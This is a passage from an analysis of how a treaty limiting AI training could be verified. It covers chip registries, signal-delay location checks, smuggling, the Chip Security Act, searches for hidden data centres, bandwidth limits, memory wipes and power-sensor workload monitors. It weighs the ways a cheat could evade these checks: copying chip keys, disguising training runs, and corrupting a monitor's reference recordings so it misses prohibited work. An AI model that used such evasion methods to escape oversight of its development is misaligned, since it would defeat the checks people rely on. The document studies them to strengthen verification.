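Tom Davidson, who broadly sympathises with Plan A, argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a slowdown could leave the world in more danger if it failed. The "dry tinder" is the computing power that accumulates while the rules hold back software. Total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day.

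At that speed, a verification system that took several days to detect a violation would be too slow. Davidson also suspects that a cheat could use millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Even if the victim knew about the cheating, it might not respond, because if China destroyed American data centres, it could expect to lose its own. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other could, in this case, keep the honest side from punishing the cheat.

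Davidson worries about China's gains as well. In Plan A's figures, China's compute rises from a tenth of America's before the deal to more than half by 2040, and American algorithms become public. Davidson leans towards having governments instead first stop the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version with limits on compute would be easier to enforce.

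The objection matters less the more dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the deal could make things much worse.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more generally that monitoring may reveal a violation but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and technology change. The states would also still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Astral Codex Ten, which favours Plan A, cites a recent example that supports the first point. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear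 treaty in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026 despite its provisions for inspection. The blog concludes that any AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

The chipmaker Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. According to Forethought, the company also successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding controls, but its security argument does not depend on that interest. Plan A would eventually let a foreign rival stop a country's AI chips remotely, and anyone who stole that ability could do the same.

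Other critics fear the effects on ordinary people and small developers, and some have called Plan A's chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. Astral Codex Ten answers that factories and data centres would bear nearly all the burden, and compares the rules to those for addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The blog concedes a real loss of freedom, because after 2030 Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. But a government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish, which would concentrate power in the companies that already had the best models.

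Compliance might favour large companies, because a firm with ten data centres can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff across all of them. Plan A forecasts the opposite, with about ten companies in three to six countries each having at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. The forecast assumes that governments carry out the whole plan.

Of these critics, Davidson would keep the idea of a slowdown but change the method, while Nvidia objects to a particular kind of control. Anyone who concludes that governments should build nothing must also assume that AI development without verified limits will be tolerable, or that governments will find another way to limit it. Astral Codex Ten doubts this and asks those who reject Plan A to propose an alternative that addresses the same dangers.

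### Where the views divide on the facts

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how much secrecy or freedom is worth giving up. But each position also depends on facts that somebody could investigate:

- How many chips could a state hide, and what could it do with them? The top of the AI Futures Project's range is fourteen times the bottom. A figure well above 1.4% would weaken every plan that concentrates on declared data centres.
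- Can monitoring equipment withstand a state that owns the building it is in? If skilled attackers keep defeating the pilots, governments that want an early agreement will have to rely on inspectors or on shutting machines down.
- How much would foreign inspectors learn that spies and hackers have not already found out? The less there is to learn, the weaker the case for waiting for hardware that protects secrets.
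- How quickly could Chinese developers advance if American ones paused? A year would give Washington time to start with domestic rules, but a few months might not.
- Will the tools be ready before highly capable systems arrive? Estimates for rules on data-centre computation range from one or two years for Plan A's equipment to five years of serious effort in Harack and colleagues' assessment.
- How long would it take for a violation to do irreversible damage? If the answer is months, periodic inspections and diplomacy could work. If it is days, monitoring would have to be continuous, and governments would have to decide on their response in advance.

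## Can the world's AI chips be located and counted?

Chipmakers had produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI could identify the companies that owned 15.7 million of them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, it is often unclear which building the chips are in.

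A verifier therefore has to count new chips as factories make them and search for the ones already sold. The counting is much easier.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

New AI chips pass through very few factories. TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors, depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. If monitoring failed, governments could still halt production.

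A registry would give each chip an entry at the packaging plant, listing its serial number, its owner and where it is supposed to be. The entry would change whenever someone sold, moved, repaired or scrapped the chip. Memory sales could provide an independent check, because every chip of a given model uses the same amount of memory. If memory makers delivered enough for a million chips and the registry listed only 950,000, inspectors would ask where the rest of the memory had gone.

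After leaving the factory, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but that is expensive and open to abuse. If each seller is responsible for a chip only until the next sale, responsibility eventually passes to the smuggler. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip should be, however often it changes hands.

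Inspectors can check a random sample of chips on site. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips at one data centre and has secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random from the registry, has about a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. This works only if the company can't borrow replacements from another building first, so the visit must be at short notice. Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy, so it would be better for inspectors to have each chip identify itself cryptographically.

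Because chips sometimes fail, an owner could easily cheat by reporting working ones as scrap. A company with a million chips that falsely wrote off 2% of them in a year would gain 20,000 undeclared chips. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations, the cap in the earlier example, in about 145 days. Inspectors would need to collect discarded chips or watch them being destroyed.

### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

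Between inspections, a verifier can check a chip's location over the internet. The procedure is short:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature against the matching public key in the registry, which confirms that the reply came from a holder of that private key.
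4. The server converts the time between question and answer into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually even closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to calculate the signature. A cautious verifier would use the 1,500 km limit, because a cheat might use a microwave link, which is faster than fibre.

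Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's large southern island, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds isn't on the Chinese mainland. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A slow answer may therefore mean that the chip is in another country or only that the network is congested. Using several servers makes the estimate more precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which at the speed of light corresponds to a timing error of about a fifth of a millisecond. At that accuracy, a verifier could tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

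*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), preferred signal delay to satellite navigation because GPS signals are easier to fake, though it acknowledged that satellite navigation is much more precise. It also found that a software-only version of the signal-delay method would be feasible and fairly cheap to put on chips in the near future.

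The method locates the private key, and the verifier assumes that the key is still in the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could leave a cheap computer in the approved data centre to answer every challenge while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Without the key, the smuggler would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, and the delay would reveal that the chip had moved. Chip designers try to prevent copying by creating the key inside the chip and never letting software read it. However, researchers have broken other security hardware, so there is little reason to expect such a key to stay secret from a determined state. A chip maker that kept copies of the keys could also forge the location of any chip it sold.

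Chips can also stop responding because they are broken, in a warehouse, on a network without internet access or smuggled. If 1% of a million registered chips were unresponsive at any time, the verifier would have 10,000 to investigate, though very few would have been smuggled.

### What smuggling reveals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling is some evidence of how well a state can track chips now. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they were all as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach the 10^26 cap in under a week.

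The estimate of how many chips are smuggled is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise compares the trade to an iceberg. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half the trade is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to map likely routes for chips into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Bloomberg also reported that more than 8,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company (cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Reuters reported that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments (quoted in Reason's *Trump's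 Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025).

Smuggled chips would not necessarily be hidden from a treaty verifier. Many of the 450,000 smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centres that China would declare if an agreement made the chips legal. The figure is better evidence of how many chips can get past current controls than of how many a state could conceal from inspectors.

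CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically, including signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four of its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. They recommend using signal delay for routine checks and inspectors to follow up suspicious results. They want a certified third party to operate the signal-delay servers because a company that ran them itself would have a conflict of interest.

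CSET is lukewarm about location verification overall. It considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and the checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' expenses. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also believes the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. The simulation compares the two methods with each other, so signal delay could perform better in every scenario and still catch only a modest share of diverted chips.

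*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a more recent IAPS report, examines what governments could put in place within about a year. Avellar warns that a company could stage a video tour or generate the pictures with AI, and that signal delay reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. The report also suggests searching company records automatically to find buyers with concealed owners. These searches can stop a bad sale, but they can't show what happens to the chips afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar suggests accrediting private auditors to do much of the work. Avellar sees export controls as a chance to test tools that a treaty might later need.

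*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little by itself. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about location is sound, and a registry can't solve that problem. The feasibility objection is less convincing now that Nvidia is running a tracking service for a large number of chips.

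### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version contained the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

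The act leaves much to the Commerce Department's discretion. The version offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. Signal delay and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips would also qualify if the department is satisfied that the company keeps them under secure and continuous control, though these statements are still self-reports. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The text does not direct the department to demand a kill switch or physical changes to hardware, and the department could waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

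*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, compares the committee's March version of the bill with the original from May 2025. The main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year, and improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a company might have time to move chips before the auditors came.

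The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says the company's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes what chipmakers and their customers would spend on the mechanisms.

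Nvidia offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30 the company said it would require specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use it, but gave no date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News reports that nobody outside Nvidia has checked the company's figures. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support. A well-resourced adversary might be able to fake these reports.

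Location checks also miss cloud rental, because a Chinese developer can use a chip in Malaysia remotely while the checks correctly show that it hasn't moved. A former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Enforcing that would mean checking customers as well as hardware.

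These measures would meet only some of a treaty's needs. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, which are the ones China would most want to count, and American export law can't require trackers on chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. China would also have little reason to trust servers run by a US-certified contractor or keys created by an American company. For a treaty, each side would probably need its own servers near the other's data centres and a way to check how the keys were made. The export rules could still provide practical experience, including how often chips stop responding and how many false alarms a working system produces.

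### Searching for undeclared data centres

A registry can't include chips hidden before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. They expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as better algorithms allow violations at smaller sites. Their figures are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips of any type.

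| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for such a small building | 290 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Similar to equipment on 43% of US commercial buildings | 80 years |

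Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, which makes them a natural first step. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to classify satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites in Clymer's sample. A state could put the machines inside a working factory, where the cooling equipment would attract no attention. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across, but like satellites they can photograph only the outside, and the state can close its airspace to them.

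Electricity records show a building's pattern of power use, which can't be seen from its roof. Most buildings use less power at night, but a data centre's demand stays high and flat. So does the demand of a cold store, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that never stops. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those figures are from 2023 and probably too low. The verifier also needs the cooperation of the utility, which the state under suspicion may own. A site powered by its own generators would not appear in the records.

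Insiders may know what the machines are for, which is very hard to tell from outside. Suppose that 200 people know about a secret cluster and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A whistleblower programme can raise each person's chance of reporting by offering money, anonymity and a safe place to live. But assuming independence overstates the chance of a report, because a state that can frighten one employee into silence can usually do the same to the rest, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that no cluster exists.

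Inspectors can actively seek information through interviews. They might ask two technicians separately where a shipment of servers went, then compare the answers with the registry. Contradictions would suggest where to look next. However, the state can coach its staff and leave the people who run a hidden site off any employee list it gives inspectors. Interviews are probably most useful for catching the diversion of declared chips, because ordinary warehouse workers and drivers may have seen it happen.

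Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit spies and track purchases of cooling equipment without relying on what a state declares. Their evidence is hard to use in public, because a government that explained how it knew about a site might lose the source. If it didn't explain, other countries would have to trust its claim. An agency could instead tell inspectors which building to visit, and everyone could examine the evidence they found there.

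### How many chips would escape

The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors under Plan A would find 98.5% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, missing about 300,000. It estimates that China could secretly obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute by starting a year before the deal. If all chips were equally fast, that would be between 20,000 and 283,000 chips.

Public information can't yet confirm that inspectors would find 98.5% of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder of about a million chips is more than three times the project's 300,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since governments could order companies to open their sales ledgers and Epoch AI can't. The assumption that China would have only a year to prepare is a more serious problem, because smugglers have been operating for longer than that. 450,000 chips would be about 2.2% of the world total, above the top of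 the project's range. But China would still have to keep them out of any data centre that inspectors visited, and older chips make up a smaller share of compute than of the chip count.

Whether 1% is small depends on the rule. By the project's calculation, even 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. But if the rule were a fixed cap of 10^26 operations per training run, 20,000 H100-equivalents could violate it in about five months, and 283,000 could do so in ten days. So even if the project's range is right, it can't support a ban on every training run above that cap, though it may support a limit on the much larger effort that Plan A is meant to prevent.

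### A trial with real attackers

A field trial could replace several of these guesses with measurements. To test the registry, a government could enrol 10,000 chips at data centres in several countries and pay a skilled team to secretly steal 100 of them. The team could copy keys, swap labels, bribe an actor playing a warehouse manager, or report working chips as broken. A separate group of verifiers, who did not know which chips were missing, would try to find them by measuring signal delay and making a limited number of inspections. The organisers would record how many stolen chips the verifiers found, how long it took, and how many owners they wrongly accused.

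To test whether analysts can find hidden sites, the organisers could recruit data-centre owners who had never publicised their buildings and challenge analysts to find the buildings within a set area. If the analysts found all 59 sites in a trial where the sites were about the same size, the organisers could be 95% confident that the method detects at least 95% of such sites. They could make the test harder by adding a smaller number of deliberately concealed sites. These could use banks of electric heaters instead of chips, since the heaters would draw the same power and give off the same heat. The trial would still underestimate how well a state could hide sites if it had years to prepare and could imprison anyone who talked.

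The most informative number might be the cost of copying a chip's key. If attackers can copy a key for less than a chip sells for on the black market, location checks based on signal delay will catch only careless smugglers, and inspectors will have to count the chips by hand.

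## Can physical limits and sensors show what a data centre is doing?

After inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still have to work out whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. The least intrusive methods do this without reading any code, weights or messages. Some restrict the machines so that large-scale training becomes impractically slow while inference is almost unaffected. Others use physical measurements, usually of power draw, to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Both could support inference-only verification, which checks that chips only run permitted models and do not train new ones.

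### Slowing the traffic between racks

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model and process different data. After each step, which might take ten seconds, the groups keep their copies identical by exchanging gradients, which specify how much each weight should change. Copies that are answering customers don't need to exchange anything, because each one handles its requests independently.

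*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would move about 100,000 MB a second in and out of each group of chips, while inference would need about 1 MB a second. A limit on the connections between racks could therefore stop training and barely affect inference. For a trillion-parameter model, one update at one byte per parameter is a million megabytes. If each rack could send or receive only 10 MB a second, that update would take about 28 hours to send, and a run of 10,000 updates would take more than 30 years.

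*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to build such a limit into hardware. One joins a fixed set of chips into a "pod" with fast connections inside and very slow ones to the outside. The other puts an adjustable cap on how many chips can work together. In an existing data centre, engineers could unplug the fast cables between racks and put a limiter on the slower network that carries customers' requests. An inspector could easily see that the cables were missing.

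Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of around a hundred chips and aim to make large training runs about 100 times slower. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would then train only as fast as a cluster of 1,000 chips and take about eight years to reach the cap of 10^26 operations. A much stricter limit would add little if about 1% of the country's chips were hidden, because it would then be faster to cheat with the hidden chips.

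Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two connected machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 GB a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kB a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kB a second, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. A limit of 1 MB a second would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded that limit, so a real scheme would need a separate, supervised channel for approved models.

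Their prototype relied on software on the prover's own machines, so a treaty would need an inspected device instead.

### Training that needs little communication

Developers have been learning to train with less network traffic for reasons unrelated to treaties, mainly to pool chips over the internet. In one method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before sharing what has changed. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had their two machines share updates once every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. They concluded that their limit withstood this test, though a frontier cluster is far larger than two machines.

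*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Using SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. This made each update more than 146 times smaller than a full update at four bytes per parameter. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating.

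For a trillion-parameter model, the same compression would reduce an update from 4 TB to about 27 GB, which a rack limited to 10 MB a second could send in 46 minutes. If the rack trained for 30 ten-second steps between updates, it would need 51 minutes to do five minutes of training, roughly a tenfold slowdown. The 100,000-chip cluster would perform like 10,000 chips and reach the cap in about 290 days. That is still a serious obstacle, but well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

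The tenfold figure could be too low or too high. It counts only what a rack sends, whereas each participant in Covenant-72B also downloaded everyone else's updates. For 20 racks under the same limit, those downloads would take about 14 hours per round, unless the developer found a way to combine the updates first. But if the racks could share updates every 500 steps with no loss of quality, sending them would make training only about one and a half times slower.

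Nobody has published a test of the method at frontier scale. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of that scale, and a frontier data centre would have to coordinate thousands of racks rather than 20 participants. It is also unclear how much the method lowers model quality. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but it did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. A convincing comparison would require training the same model on the same data with and without the fast network.

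*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a sceptical assessment from 2026, raises a different objection. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference and need little communication. The assessment concludes that bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow this kind of training, especially if the developer also had a small hidden cluster. By its estimate, adding stricter measures could gain governments at least a year, unless AI systems were already inventing better algorithms quickly.

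### Wiping the memory

One such measure is to erase the racks regularly. A bandwidth limit slows the exchange of updates, but a rack can still train by itself for weeks and accumulate a large change in the model. After a wipe, the operator could reload only models that the verifier had approved. An unapproved trillion-parameter model would need 28 hours to come back through the 10 MB/s limit, so a daily wipe would erase it before it had fully arrived.

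The verifier can't just ask the machine whether its memory is empty, because the operator's software would supply the answer. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that avoids this problem:

1. The verifier sends the machine a random starting number.
2. From that number the machine calculates a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
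4. The verifier checks the answers against its own calculation.

A machine that secretly kept other data would not have room for all the values, so it would have to recalculate the missing ones. In Amodo Design's setup, recalculating a value takes at least 65,536 operations, and the processor can perform only about 40,900 in a millisecond. The machine must fill all its memory at once, or the operator could move the secret data between disks to avoid the wipe.

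In the first tests, writing one terabyte to a disk took about 95 minutes, because the disk slowed sharply after the first 12 GB. Amodo Design estimates that wiping an Nvidia GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take about 24 hours. This estimate is scaled up from one slow disk, and writing to several disks in parallel might be much faster. Without the disks, the estimate falls to 43 minutes, a figure the firm published after finding that its first analysis had omitted part of a security requirement. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the machine's time at 43 minutes and all of it at 24 hours. The firm is now looking at faster disk wipes and at data centres that keep storage outside the racks.

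The wipe also leaves some memory intact, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. In a trial on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the program erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 MB. Amodo Design thinks it can leave less than about 1 GB unwiped, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. Disks are harder to wipe because they contain spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, which could amount to many terabytes across a rack.

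According to the sceptical assessment, a daily wipe is far too infrequent to stop a developer who needs to restore only a small model or part of a large one. More than 99.99% of memory would have to be wiped every few minutes, and a process that takes 43 minutes is too slow for that. For now, wipes look more useful against someone secretly training a very large model than against someone adjusting small ones.

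### What a power meter can measure

Verifiers can use sensors to look for signs of forbidden work without interfering with the machines. Power is the obvious thing to measure, because every calculation uses energy and a verifier can clamp a meter around a cable without touching the operator's software.

The simplest use of an energy meter would be to estimate how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* why this works badly. The metered energy is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one uses, plus an overhead for idle circuits and cooling. On the A100 chips they measured, an operation in the declared work used from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on the data. The verifier has to allow for the high end of that range, so if the declared work in fact used less, the difference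 could have powered undeclared computing.

In the worst case, the meter's readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed one because chips run faster in simpler formats. This figure is an upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity in a test. The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the declared work and also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. It falls to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power.

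Even a ratio of 0.059, or 5.9%, is well above the 2% accuracy assumed in the earlier example of a log and a meter. If that ratio held for the cluster of 100,000 chips, hidden work could reach 10^26 operations in about six and a half months.

A meter is better at recognising the kind of work. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange gradients, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. In simulations, the adapted method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute windows of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the windows without training. It needs only a meter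 that takes two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Against the most effective disguise tested, the method detected runs in as few as 27% of five-minute windows. Real runs last much longer, and over a full day the method detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-positive rate of about one data centre in a thousand.

All of this is simulated, because operators keep measurements of whole facilities secret. The method looks for rhythms between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. If a frontier model took ten seconds per step, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suppose, its main rhythm would fall below this range, and the verifier would have to widen the search. Other repetitive work, including some large batches of inference, can also produce a regular rhythm. Some operators may install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, in which case the meter would have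 to be between the batteries and the chips.

### Recording the permitted work

A sensor on an individual chip gets a much clearer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They trained a classifier on 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then tested four kinds of disguised training, each time with a classifier trained on the other three kinds but not the one being tested. This detected at least 99% of cases for three kinds and 48 to 88% for the fourth. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

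Gargiulo and Kulp compare this with a study by Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier used the chip's own sensors. It detected an average of 98.2% of cases across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6% of cases of the hardest kind. The sensor readings also pass through the operator's software, which could replace them with readings from a day without prohibited activity.

All these classifiers learn from examples of AI training, so a new way of disguising it may defeat them. In November, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares everything the chip will do, and the verifier records what that work looks like and flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had already proposed the idea, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with an external sensor.

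Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200, covering idle time, inference, open training and five ways of disguising training. The detector was a one-class model, meaning it learned only from permitted work, here idle time and the two stages of inference (reading a prompt and generating an answer). It scored how unusual each five-second window was. Kimpson set the threshold using a separate recording of permitted work, and the monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded it.

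The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including all five kinds of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 of them, however, an alarm was already on when the training began. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are excellent, but the experiment was small. The model on the chip had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The disguises did not adapt to the detector or include the one that had reduced detection most in the earlier studies. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, so Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors ask about before they accuse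 anyone.

The greatest danger is a bad reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which any inspector would have noticed. But when idle time was missing only from the examples the model learned from, and was still in the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarm on permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Including a small amount of training in the threshold recording had a similar effect, reducing detection of one hidden run to zero.

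Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recordings over several days, because with a reference from one session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. They would also need to run known examples of training to check that the monitor still flags them. Obvious examples are not enough, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training in the case where detection of the hidden run fell to zero.

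### One alarm in 8.8 hours, times 100,000

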